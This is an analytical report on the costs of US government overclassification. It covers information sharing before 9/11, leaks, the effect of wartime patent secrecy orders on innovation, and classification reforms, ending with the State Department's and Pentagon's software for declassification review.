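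### Police, troops, companies and allies

Goitein and Shapiro argue that overclassification keeps information from state and local police, who may be the first to meet a suspect. In April 2001, for example, an Oklahoma state trooper stopped Hazmi for speeding, gave him a ticket and let him go. The trooper could not have known that the CIA had connected Hazmi to a terrorist meeting. But the FBI didn't know either, so sharing the FBI's information with local police would not have been enough.

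When General John Hyten ran Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, he invited Admiral Harry Harris, the commander in the Pacific, to a briefing. The rules allowed only the two of them to see it, and not even their three-star deputies, according to The Washington Times (2020). This could be dangerous, because a deputy might have to take over in an emergency. Hyten, who was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2019 to 2021, called such cases "just unbelievably ridiculous," but he didn't describe an operation that went wrong because of one.

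Hyten was especially critical of secrecy about space. In the National Archives' *Gen. Hyten Finds Over-classification of Space Information Undermines National Security, Promises Reform* (2020), he argued that it delayed sharing with allies and industry and weakened deterrence, because "you can't deter people if everything you have is in the black." (A program is "in the black" when its existence or details are secret.) General John Raymond, the head of the Space Force, made a similar complaint. He wanted to give commercial companies more access to classified information so they could work more closely with the military, according to the National Archives' *Space Operations Chief Decries Over-classification and its Effect on Operations* (2021).

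Hyten is right in principle that a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. But an enemy who knows too much about a weapon can find a way to defeat it, so the government often has to reveal a capability while keeping the details secret. The Navy could advertise its Lantern radar, for instance, while hiding the range at which the radar loses track of small drones.

Hyten wanted better choices about what to hide rather than openness in general, and he also saw some advantages in secrecy. In Air Force Times' *Risk aversion and secrecy are costing US its military advantage* (2021), he said that the only programs he knew of that had moved fast in recent years were ones he couldn't talk about. He said that when a program is secret, "nobody's checking your homework," so it can survive setbacks that might otherwise get it canceled. Secrecy may speed up development by keeping critics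 away, although the military may also give its secret programs more money and better staff. While he led Strategic Command, Hyten had complained to Congress about unclassified details of a new nuclear missile appearing in the press, according to FAS.

Avril Haines, who oversaw all the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, was the most senior official to make the broader case. In January 2022, she wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system undermined national security by making it harder to share information promptly with intelligence partners, overseers and the public. That May she told another group of senators that "overclassification is a national security problem," according to Nextgov's *U.S. Spy Chief Reiterates ‘Overclassification’ Concerns* (2022). Her opinion carries weight because she had access to almost everything and was criticizing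 a system she helped to run. But her letter contained no example of an operation that secrecy had damaged, and she was partly arguing for more resources.

In a similar statement, the Pentagon said in an October 2026 memo that outdated classification procedures were a "dysfunction" that was "endangering" its mission, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The memo announced a program to fix the problem, so the Pentagon had a reason to make it sound serious.

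Obstacles other than classification also limit sharing. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), a NATO official complained that the alliance's 32 members were sharing even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds, a problem that declassifying American documents would not solve.

Other officials worry about releasing too much. In July 2026 President Trump said his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official warned that careless releases could expose ways of hacking foreign computers, damage relationships with other countries or get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). That warning is a prediction, as are many of the warnings about too much secrecy.

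### Leaks after wider sharing

After 2001 the government gave more people access to more information, and some of them leaked it. The clearest case is Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq who in 2010 gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had put its cables on a military network partly so that other agencies could use them, as the 9/11 reformers wanted. After the leak, the department cut off that access.

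Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor who gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013, is weaker evidence against sharing between agencies. Much of what he took came from the NSA itself, so restrictions on what the FBI or the Army could see would not have stopped him. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His job was to maintain computer systems, so the need-to-know rule still barred him from reading the documents, but the computers he used didn't enforce it.

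These leaks show that expanding access before building controls on searching and copying is risky, but they don't prove that wider sharing was a mistake. The government could have let Manning search for cables about Iraq while blocking her from copying thousands about other countries. It could also have used the query records that the 9/11 Commission recommended to spot unusual searches.

The 2005 commission on weapons of mass destruction had warned about this in *Information Sharing*, writing that adding many people to a network without good security could expose intelligence sources. Even an accidental disclosure could lead to "dead agents" or ruin a technical system that had cost billions of dollars and taken over a decade to acquire. The commission thought limiting access would often be right, but it didn't want the agencies that collected the information to decide, because they had good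 reasons to protect their sources and little reason to care about everyone else's needs.

The people responsible for sharing information and the people responsible for security usually reported to different bosses. Small disputes between them went unresolved, and large ones went to senior managers who had little time for them. The commission therefore proposed putting one official in charge of both. In theory, an official who answers for both leaks and missed warnings has a reason to weigh one against the other. But this would work only if the official's superiors noticed missed warnings as readily as leaks, and missed warnings are much harder to see.

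### How much of the cost can anyone prove?

We know from the 9/11 cases that some people lacked specific facts that their colleagues had. How many people died as a result is a matter of judgment. To use an invented number, suppose better sharing in June 2001 would have had a 1 in 20 chance of preventing attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people. The failure to share would then account for about 150 expected deaths. This is how secrecy could do enormous expected harm even if it probably made no difference.

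Generalizing from these cases requires care for two reasons. First, investigators study disasters, so they find the warnings that would have helped and rarely count the attacks that secrecy prevented by keeping an informant alive. Second, they know in hindsight which warnings mattered. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. A warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among them. Sharing everything would have given each analyst more of these warnings to read.

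The harm from needless classification is harder to show than the harm from narrow access. If the government had declassified every harmless document in 2001, the Cole investigators would still not have known about Mihdhar's visa, because that was a real secret that the CIA needed to share with them.

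## What has secrecy cost science and invention?

Secrecy slows research by stopping scientists and inventors from building on one another's work. The best measurement comes from the Second World War, when the United States ordered the owners of about 11,200 patent applications to keep their inventions secret. The orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but they also seem to have delayed later inventions by a few years and driven some companies out of the affected fields. Many of the orders were probably justified, so these are costs of secrecy in general, not just of overclassification. Expert panels have usually thought that secrecy does serious damage to science, but they relied mostly on examples and their members' experience.

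### Secret patents in the Second World War

A secrecy order forbids an inventor to publish or patent an invention. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross studied the orders the Patent Office issued between 1940 and 1945, which covered about 1 in 25 applications. When an application looked relevant to defense, examiners sent it to reviewers from four agencies. Any one agency could get an order imposed, but all four had to agree before the office would lift it. An official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in effect.

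Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also found 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy but did not order kept secret. He excluded patents from the atomic bomb project, most of which stayed secret after the war.

He couldn't simply compare secret patents with the rest, because officials had chosen the important ones to keep secret. Later patents cited the secret ones over 1.5 times as often as they cited typical patents from the same field and year, so a crude comparison would make secrecy look good for an invention.

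Gross instead compared inventions that were kept secret for different lengths of time. Most of the orders ended on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy does harm, the secret patents from 1940 should have done worse than those from 1945, relative to other patents from the same field and year.

They did, but only for inventors outside the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran the government's wartime research. In this group, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely than those from 1940 to get at least one later citation. About 86 percent of all patents in the group got one, so the difference is large. Gross found no such pattern among patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret. He also found none in owners' citations of their own earlier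 patents, which makes sense because a secrecy order can't hide an invention from its owner.

He found no effect among the government's research contractors or in the full sample. Contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, which may explain why their results differed. But the effect he did find appears only when he splits the sample, so it deserves less confidence than one that appears in the full sample.

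The method also depends on officials having used the same standard throughout the war. The share of reviewed applications they made secret rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945. If they had become less selective, the later secret patents would have been less important on average, and the true harm would be larger than Gross's estimate. If examiners were sending them better candidates, some of the apparent harm could be unreal. Gross found little sign of this, because traits that predict citations, such as a patent's length, stayed stable.

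Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Secrecy therefore seems to have delayed this later work or prevented one round of it, without causing the original inventions to be permanently forgotten. Patent examiners supplied most of the citations, so a citation means that a later invention resembled an earlier one, not that its inventor had read about it.

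### Companies that changed direction

Gross also compared how often patent owners, mostly companies, filed in a field before and after the war. The table shows how much an owner's chance of filing any patent in a field fell when all of its wartime applications there had been secret, compared with when almost none had been.

| Patent owners | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 points | 30 points | 25 points |
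| Outside the government's research program | 40 points | 38 points | 26 points |
| Fewer than 20 patents before the war | 67 points | 65 points | 40 points |

Government contractors showed no clear change. They could still sell a secret invention to the military, while a small company with no government customer might have nothing to sell until the secrecy order ended.

Another possible explanation is that the military stopped buying in 1945. A company with many secret patents was probably working on something useful in war, and it might have left the field when those sales ended. Gross found that the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. He also couldn't be certain whether companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents. He thinks they invented less, because small companies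 changed the most, and they are less able than large ones to protect inventions without patents.

Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents to see whether secrecy kept products off the market. About 10 percent of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in a typical catalog. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The evidence covers only one company, and other products may have done the same jobs in the meantime. Like the citation evidence, though, it shows a delay of a few years.

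### Did the orders keep the inventions secret?

Gross tracked how often other writers used 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other patents, although the secret inventions were more important. From 1945 they became more common, both in other patents and in the books that Google has scanned, and Gross concluded that the secrecy orders had worked.

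This is harder to interpret because the government also relaxed many other restrictions when the war ended in 1945, and any of them could have held back the same words. The test also measures what the public could read, but a foreign government has other sources. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union secrets from the atomic bomb project, which was under much tighter control than an ordinary patent application.

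The study shows that secrecy can succeed and still do a lot of harm. It doesn't show whether the orders did more good than harm. That depends on how much Germany or Japan would have gained from the inventions, which nobody has measured.

### Secrecy orders today

Secrecy orders continued after the war under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 were in effect, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. New orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. A patent lawyer's February 2026 video, *Your patent sucks*, gave a total of 6,543 orders in effect.

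New orders are still far less common than they were during the war. Squires (2026) told Congress that the Patent Office received about 475,000 applications in fiscal 2025, 2 percent more than the year before. The 356 new orders in 2024 affected about 1 application in 1,300. Some orders are also fairly mild. They range from a ban on exports, which still lets the owner disclose the invention for ordinary business, to full classification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

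Most of these inventions come from the government or its contractors. Nestor (2026) calculated in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that orders on private inventors averaged about 15 a year from fiscal 2020 to 2024. Gross found the clearest harm among inventors without government ties, so that kind of harm is probably small today. But nearly all the orders he studied ended in 1945, while agencies can now renew an order every year without limit. In fiscal 2024, they lifted only 40 orders, under 1 percent of those in force.

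The incentives still favor secrecy. The Patent Office must issue an order when an agency asks for one and can't lift it until the agency agrees. A 1980 House report in the U.S. Congressional Serial Set said the office "waits table for invention secrecy." Inventors can ask the agency for compensation, which in theory would make officials notice the cost of an order, but the same report, as quoted by Nestor, called this right "more illusory than real."

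Private inventors may also have no warning of a secrecy order, because the government keeps its current list of sensitive technologies secret. The last list it released in readable form, from 1971, included solar generators and inflatable rafts. Nestor points out that patent law lets inventors publish an invention and still apply for an American patent up to a year later, so an order can arrive after the invention is already public.

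### Research that starts out secret

Nuclear scientists face a stricter rule under the Atomic Energy Act. Restricted Data is secret from the start, so they have to wait for the government to release a subject before they can publish on it. The Moynihan Commission reported that 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification decisions rested on the Act.

The rule can apply to people who don't work for the government. In 1979 a federal court barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs are made. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's guide for Energy Department classifiers, mentions the case. The article's author said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

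Information that starts out secret stays secret until someone reviews it, which can take a long time. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1993) was the first fundamental review of the policy for nuclear weapons information in over 45 years. Critics told the Moynihan Commission that the release process ignored scientific change and the large amount of nuclear information that was already public. SEAB (1997), a panel advising the Energy Secretary, recommended changing the law so that nuclear information would become secret only after the government decided to classify it.

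### Two approaches to fusion

Fusion research looks like a natural experiment, because the United States declassified magnetic confinement decades before inertial confinement. Magnetic confinement holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields, while inertial confinement crushes a small pellet of fuel, usually with lasers. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all worked on magnetic confinement in secret in the 1950s, then made their research public at a conference in Geneva in 1958. Their scientists discovered that they had tried some of the same designs and run into the same instabilities.

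Inertial confinement stayed secret for longer because its physics overlaps with that of hydrogen bombs. American scientists published the basic idea in 1972, but the government kept much of the work on fuel targets secret until the early 1990s.

Openness helped magnetic fusion most clearly about a decade after Geneva. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported remarkably high temperatures in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak. Many Western scientists were skeptical, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures in 1969. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak. If the field had still been secret, Western scientists might have heard about the results from a spy, but they could hardly have sent a team to check them.

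Yet laser fusion, the more secret approach, succeeded first by the most obvious measure. In December 2022 an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. By then, no magnetic machine had released more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel.

That isn't evidence that secrecy helps. The facility cost billions of dollars, which Congress provided largely because the experiments help maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. The government also built it after declassifying most of the field. The two approaches pose very different engineering problems, so one could have succeeded first whatever the secrecy rules were.

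The effects we can attribute to secrecy are narrower. It caused duplicated work before 1958, and later left Japanese and German researchers to work out things about laser targets that Americans already knew. A better test would compare narrow topics within inertial confinement to see whether research on each one sped up when the government declassified it. Even that test could mislead if officials declassified topics because other countries were already making progress on them.

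### What the expert panels concluded

The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on secrecy led by the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its nine members included Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the hydrogen bomb. They thought the Pentagon could reduce the amount of secret scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. Research and most early development would be open. Secrecy would start near the "blueprint" stage, when detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques become valuable to a rival, and would usually end within one to five years.

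The task force's main reason was that technical secrets don't last. It guessed that tightly controlled information stayed secret for about five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on more than one year for anything vital. As evidence, it said that secrecy had not delayed the British or Chinese hydrogen bombs for long. But Britain took about five years after the first American test, and China took nearly fifteen. Secrecy may not have caused much of the delay, since some of that time went into building factories and training scientists, but the example still doesn't support a one-year rule.

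The task force also argued that openness had helped American industry. The country's lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after the government released wartime research in 1946, and work on civilian nuclear reactors sped up after the government opened that field in the mid-1950s. Openness may have helped in both cases, but these fields were also attracting money and people for other reasons. The task force's third example, the transistor, had developed through mostly open research, so there was no period of secrecy for comparison.

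The task force acknowledged that it had limited time and staff, and it examined only a few cases in detail. It looked at one project with extra limits on access, Eighth Card, and decided that the limits should never have applied. Its 90 percent figure is therefore an informed opinion about what the Pentagon could safely release, not a count of needless secrets.

In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from American universities. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The panel agreed that the Soviets were acquiring a lot of American technology, but thought very little of it came from universities or open scientific communication. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted, except for fast-moving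 technologies that had direct military uses, would help the Soviets soon and were not available from countries with looser controls.

The Corson panel had better evidence about the benefits of secrecy than most critics do, because the government showed it secret intelligence. According to the publisher's description of the National Academies report, the panel produced a classified version of its findings on that material. The panel favored open science, but readers without a clearance had to trust its summary of the intelligence.

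The National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995) appeared after the Cold War had ended and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had promised more openness. It recommended "high fences around narrow areas," which meant guarding a few sharply defined subjects very strictly and reducing or ending secrecy in the surrounding areas. The department could follow this advice without knowing how much science the country had lost to secrecy, but only if experts could identify the dangerous details and separate them from the rest of a field.

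The panels broadly agree, but we shouldn't count them as independent. They drew mostly on the same community of senior scientists, who had personal reasons to value open publication. Some stories also appear in more than one report, such as the claim about microwaves and computers, which Quist repeats.

### How secrecy slows research

Scientists who can't see earlier results may repeat them. Some repetition is useful because it catches mistakes. In 1939 three groups in three countries independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, and their agreement made the answer more believable. They could compare their results only because they published them. When two secret programs repeat each other's work, they pay for it twice and can't check their results against each other.

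Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct, because fewer experts see the work. In the 1980s physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory tested an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. A flaw in the instruments made the laser look brighter than it was, and Teller gave officials in Washington very optimistic accounts of the program. Scientists at Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, were able to help expose the flaw because they had clearances. Outside experts on X-rays couldn't examine the data, so the program depended on a few insiders being willing to argue with each other.

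Need-to-know rules make this worse by restricting conversation even among people with clearances. Quist explains that scientists in ordinary laboratories learn a lot from a few well-connected colleagues, who hear about outside work and pass it on. Scientists in secret research rely more on written reports, which can't help with problems their authors have never heard about.

Secrecy may also make scientists harder to recruit, but the evidence for this is weaker than for its other effects. The Atomic Energy Commission complained in 1949 that it struggled to hire scientists who feared they could never publish. The Defense Science Board heard similar complaints in 1970, and one member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. But the Vietnam War had made military work unpopular on campuses, which could explain much of the trouble. The prediction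 also looks too gloomy, since a small team at Lockheed flew the first stealth aircraft in great secrecy in 1977. Some scientists like secret work because it gives them money and equipment they could not get elsewhere.

Gross's study is the best evidence that secrecy slows follow-on research, but it covers only inventions whose owners wanted patents. Keeping a basic discovery secret might slow research more, because people in many fields could use it, or less, because someone else would probably make the same discovery within months.

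### Delaying a rival

The best argument for secrecy in science is that it can preserve a lead. Suppose a country is three years ahead of its rival. If secrecy delays the rival by a year and the country's own work by three months, the lead grows to three years and nine months. But if it delays the country's own work by 18 months instead of three, the lead shrinks to two and a half years.

Nobody knows how long the delays secrecy causes really are, and they vary by subject. A 1946 report on the American war effort, which Quist quotes, concluded that secrecy "merely slowed down our own production and decreased our time advantage." But openness can also do harm when only one side practices it. After a 1955 conference on atomic energy, Seitz and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if the Soviets learned everything it knew and revealed nothing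 in return.

The Soviet Union later made that mistake itself. In 1962 it let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish a theory of how radio waves scatter from edges. The United States Air Force translated his work, and Lockheed's engineers used it to design their stealth aircraft. Keeping the theory secret might have delayed the Americans and done the Soviets little harm, since they weren't using it to build such aircraft.

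Early research on nuclear fission is the usual example of justified secrecy in basic science. In 1940 American physicists voluntarily stopped publishing results that might help Germany build a bomb, but kept sharing them with colleagues in the United States working on the same problem. This avoided much of the harm that secrecy usually does to research, because most of the Americans who could use the results still got them. But stopping publication also revealed something. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from American journals, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

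The value of a delay also depends on when the danger will come. In 1945 the Tolman Committee, which advised on releasing research from the atomic bomb project, saw good reasons for secrecy if war was likely within five or ten years. It thought the same secrecy would disastrously weaken the country after perhaps twenty years. A government that always expects war soon could keep choosing secrecy for its short-term benefit and never get the long-term benefit of openness.

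Delaying the spread of weapons of mass destruction can be worthwhile even if it does nothing for the country's lead, because every year without another nuclear power or a terrorist bomb is a benefit. The Defense Science Board was too relaxed about this. It thought secrecy worked best against friends and "incompetents" and that neither posed a serious threat. That was reasonable for the race with the Soviet Union, but a terrorist group that couldn't design a weapon by itself might be very dangerous with good instructions. The case for secrecy is strongest for those instructions and much weaker for the basic science behind them, and the 1970 and 1995 panels wanted to draw the line roughly between the two.

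### Controls on unclassified research

The government can also restrict research without classifying it. Export controls can limit what American scientists tell foreigners about unclassified technology, as the Corson panel's National Academies report explained. In 1985 President Reagan adopted a policy close to the panel's advice. The government would classify the results of basic research if it needed to control them for national security, and otherwise leave them as open as the law allowed.

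The US government has since considered or adopted other controls. In 2012 the Patent Office asked whether it should extend secrecy orders to inventions that mattered for "economic security." According to Gross, companies and patent lawyers replied that this would keep technical information from inventors and drive research away from the American patent system. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from its controlled databases, which hold genetic and medical information about research volunteers. That November the Pentagon began adding new cybersecurity requirements to its contracts, which affect universities that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information.

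These newer rules limit who can use data or specify how a laboratory must store it, and most of them don't stop scientists from publishing. They may still slow research by excluding foreign collaborators and making small laboratories pay for security they can't easily afford. It is too early to measure whether they do, since the effects Gross found took several years to appear in the patent record. Agencies could make any slowdown easier to measure by introducing new controls in some fields before others, which would give researchers a comparison like the one the mass release of 1945 provided by accident.

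## Which reforms have reduced overclassification?

Automatic declassification, which opens old records unless an agency acts to keep them closed, has the clearest results of any reform. Review by people outside the agency also gets information released, though only a little at a time. Cutting the number of people who can classify information, training them and urging restraint have shown little effect, and the government has barely tried punishing people who overclassify.

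This is roughly what we should expect if officials overclassify because a harmful release hurts them more than a needless secret does. If so, a reform should work when it changes what officials stand to lose or gives the decision to someone else, while a reminder to be careful should do little. This is only a loose test, because nobody has a reliable count of needless secrets and we have to judge each reform by some other measure.

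### Fewer people with the power to classify

The number of officials with original classification authority fell by about 97 percent in half a century, from nearly 60,000 in the early 1970s to 1,661 in fiscal 2024. It was under 5,400 by 1995 and 2,362 in fiscal 2011, the lowest on record at the time according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012).

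The volume of classification did not fall with the cuts. Agencies reported 3.6 million decisions in 1995 and about 55 million in fiscal 2016, nearly all of them derivative. In 2016, original decisions fell 27 percent, to 39,240, while derivative ones rose 5 percent (Price 2017, *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*). The next year, original decisions rose by half and derivative ones fell 11 percent. Email and changes in counting may explain much of the long-term rise, so these numbers can't prove that the cuts did nothing, but they show no sign of a benefit.

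Reducing the number of officials with original classification authority probably doesn't reduce classification much, because derivative classifiers don't need that authority. If the Navy took it away from ten officials and left one to write the guide for the Lantern radar, engineers would still mark the same reports Secret. Some of the officials who lost their authority may never have used it. In fiscal 2024, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) found an agency where several people had the authority but none had made a decision in over a decade, and the agency had no classification guide. Removing their authority would lower the number of officials who hold it without changing how any document is classified.

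Original classification decisions dropped by 43 percent in fiscal 2011, when the number of classifiers was the lowest on record. But Barack Obama's new executive order had recently taken effect, so it's hard to say which change was responsible.

### Deadlines

Bill Clinton's 1995 order set a date on which historically valuable records over 25 years old would lose their classification automatically. Agencies that wanted to keep something secret had to find it and justify an exemption. By 2006, agencies had released over a billion pages.

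Clinton and George W. Bush both postponed the deadline, so it first took effect on December 31, 2006. Agencies released almost all of those pages because they were reviewing their old files before the deadline arrived. The prospect of losing control of all the files was apparently enough to make them decide which ones they wanted to keep secret.

The end of the Cold War is another possible explanation, since it made many old secrets harmless and made openness popular. But weaker deadlines suggest that the design mattered too. Richard Nixon's 1972 order also set a schedule for declassifying secrets, but CIA secretaries typed an exemption onto nearly every classified page. Under the current order, agencies need approval from the appeals panel, ISCAP, to exempt information from the 25-year rule.

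The other weak deadline comes from a 1991 law that requires the State Department to publish its documentary history of American foreign policy within 30 years of the events. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its advisory committee of historians reported that the department was missing the deadline and was unlikely to meet it soon, largely because of declassification delays. The law didn't automatically declassify documents at the deadline, so an agency could keep them secret by doing nothing. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that the White House later dismissed the whole committee.

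A shorter default classification period may also help. In fiscal 2011, agencies chose the executive order's 10-year default or a shorter period in 70 percent of original classification decisions. But this figure counts every decision equally, and one entry with a 25-year limit in a widely used classification guide could affect more documents than a hundred entries with shorter limits.

Automatic declassification does nothing about needless secrecy in the first 25 years, and it has sometimes opened records that still deserved protection, as the 2006 audit showed. It can also be slow to release the records people care about most. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) urged the release of two sets of papers that the 9/11 Commission had wanted released: a 7,000-word summary of the President's intelligence briefings on al Qaeda,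 and the transcripts of 17 interviews, including those with the President and Vice President. The commission finished work in 2004, so the 25-year default could keep its papers closed until the end of 2029.

Old documents are also delayed when they contain information from several agencies, because each agency has to approve the release. In June 2026 the State Department let other agencies release most of its information from 2006 or earlier without asking it first, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026). It is too soon to see results, but counting the pages released before and after the change would be easy.

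### The right to object

Cleared employees rarely use their right to challenge classification decisions. They made 722 challenges in fiscal 2010. In fiscal 2024, ISCAP received only one new appeal from a cleared employee, compared with 34 from people seeking the release of documents.

This fits the incentive explanation, since an employee gains nothing by winning, while a historian gets the document. Employees can also settle disputes within their agencies, so some cases would never reach the panel. Even so, too few people use this right for it to have reduced overclassification much.

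### Better classification guides

Fixing classification guides should be a powerful reform, because so many documents depend on them. Under Obama's five-year rule, agencies should have reviewed their guides at least twice by fiscal 2024, yet ISOO found fault with eight of the nine it examined that year. Besides the faults described earlier, two were unsigned or didn't name the proper official, and one lacked proper instructions on when secrecy should end.

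Most of these faults concern form, and nine guides are a small sample. The bigger weakness is that agencies review their own guides, and the people who decided to classify something have little reason to change their minds.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, went further and merged 65 classification guides into one that its staff can search online. This removed duplicate and conflicting entries, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025). The Air Force built software, called Battering Ram, to find contradictions between guides and policy. Both projects should help people who want to follow the rules, but consistent guides can still classify harmless information. Neither agency seems to have published a count of classified documents before and after its project.

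### Training and the 2010 Act

Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010, partly in response to the 9/11 Commission. The Act required regular training for classifiers and included the optional rewards and inspectors general's reviews described earlier.

Agencies reported nearly 77 million classification decisions in fiscal 2010 and 49 million in fiscal 2017, a fall of over a third. This is weak evidence that the Act worked, because American troops left Iraq and most left Afghanistan in those years, Obama's order was also taking effect, and the counts were unreliable. Better evidence comes from the inspectors general, who found that no agency had used the rewards, as agencies had no particular reason to pay people for reducing secrecy.

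Agencies also enforce the training loosely. All five that ISOO inspected in fiscal 2024 gave an acceptable annual refresher course, but only one was cutting off access to classified systems for people who skipped required training. Four couldn't prove that all their original classifiers had taken their yearly course. One agency's course for derivative classifiers left out some of the order's prohibitions on classifying. Training may still prevent some mistakes, and comparing trained and untrained staff could show how many. But training can't do much about officials who understand the rules and overclassify anyway.

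There is even less evidence that urging agencies to classify less works. In its report for fiscal 2017, ISOO called for less permissive classification decisions, according to Price. Fiscal 2017 was also the last year with a government-wide count, so nobody can tell whether agencies complied.

### The review that produced no policy

The White House review that began in June 2022 covered the main classification rules, special access programs, and "controlled unclassified information," which agencies must protect although it isn't classified. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) reported that participants had identified some important improvements, but the review had produced no new policies by the end of 2024.

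The review even slowed an existing reform. Since 2010 the government had been trying to replace each agency's own markings for sensitive unclassified information with one system. When agencies heard that the White House might rewrite that system, many paused or slowed their work on it. At the end of fiscal 2024 only half had finished their policies, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence didn't expect to finish until the end of 2029.

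Congress has done little more. The Classification Reform for Transparency Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2024, proposed a task force to narrow the standards for classification, but it didn't become law. A defense law allowed the Public Interest Declassification Board to hire up to 12 staff if it had the money. The board was still asking for stable funding in its May 2026 report.

### Software that reviews old cables

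The best-measured recent reform is at the State Department. Its reviewers can read at most about eight million pages a year. Obama's presidential library holds about 250 terabytes of digital records, which would take State about 200 years to review at that rate, though not all of them need its review.

In October 2022 the State Department began training software to copy reviewers' past decisions about diplomatic cables from 1995 and 1996. The software gives each cable a score between 0 and 1, according to *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024). It marks cables below 0.10 for release and cables above 0.90 for withholding, and people read the rest.

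Government Executive (2023) reported that in a test on over 78,000 cables from 1997, the software agreed with human reviewers about 96 percent of the time. Jeffery Charlston, who ran the department's review program, wrote in an article for the American Historical Association (2023) that the software's decisions to release were right 99.29 percent of the time and its decisions to withhold were right 81.43 percent of the time. He said it was designed to be overprotective.

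The 96 percent score is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that released every cable without reading it would have scored higher. When the department reviewed its cables from 1998, it found nothing of its own to protect in 98 percent of them.

There were 121,536 cables from 1998. The software made confident decisions on 61 percent of them, and after retraining on the reviewers' corrections it made confident decisions on about 92 percent. Reviewers checked samples of the releases and every decision to withhold:

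| Stage | Software's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Release | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| Before retraining | Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| After retraining | Release | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| After retraining | Withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

In the last row, reviewers wanted to release about 170 cables that the software would have withheld. The department attributed most of these disagreements to reviewers misreading the guidance, and said the problem went away once it explained the policy again.

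The software chose to release about 110,000 cables, and reviewers disagreed with 0.5 percent of the releases they sampled. If the sample was typical, they would have withheld about 550 of the released cables. The department withheld only about 2,400 cables in total, so the software may have missed nearly a fifth of what reviewers would have withheld. This estimate is rough because it is based on about ten disagreements. Some of the 550 cables may have been harmless, and the department hasn't published a similar test of its human reviewers, who also make mistakes.

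The State Department's procedure reverses the usual incentives, because someone has to read a cable before the department can withhold it, while most cables are released unread. This cut the number of cables people had to read by 80 percent, and the software had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). In May 2026 Timothy Kootz, a department official, said the tools were faster and more consistent than a human team, in an article sponsored by a software company (Federal News Network, 2026).

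It is less clear whether the software has reduced overclassification. It was trained on past decisions, so it will tend to repeat any excess caution in them. The department also hasn't said what share of cables its reviewers used to withhold, so we don't know whether it now withholds a smaller share or just reviews cables faster.

### The Pentagon's plans

The Pentagon wants to use AI at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an Air Force system for managing classification, to begin within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single official reference for all the department's original classification decisions, Lawrence reported.

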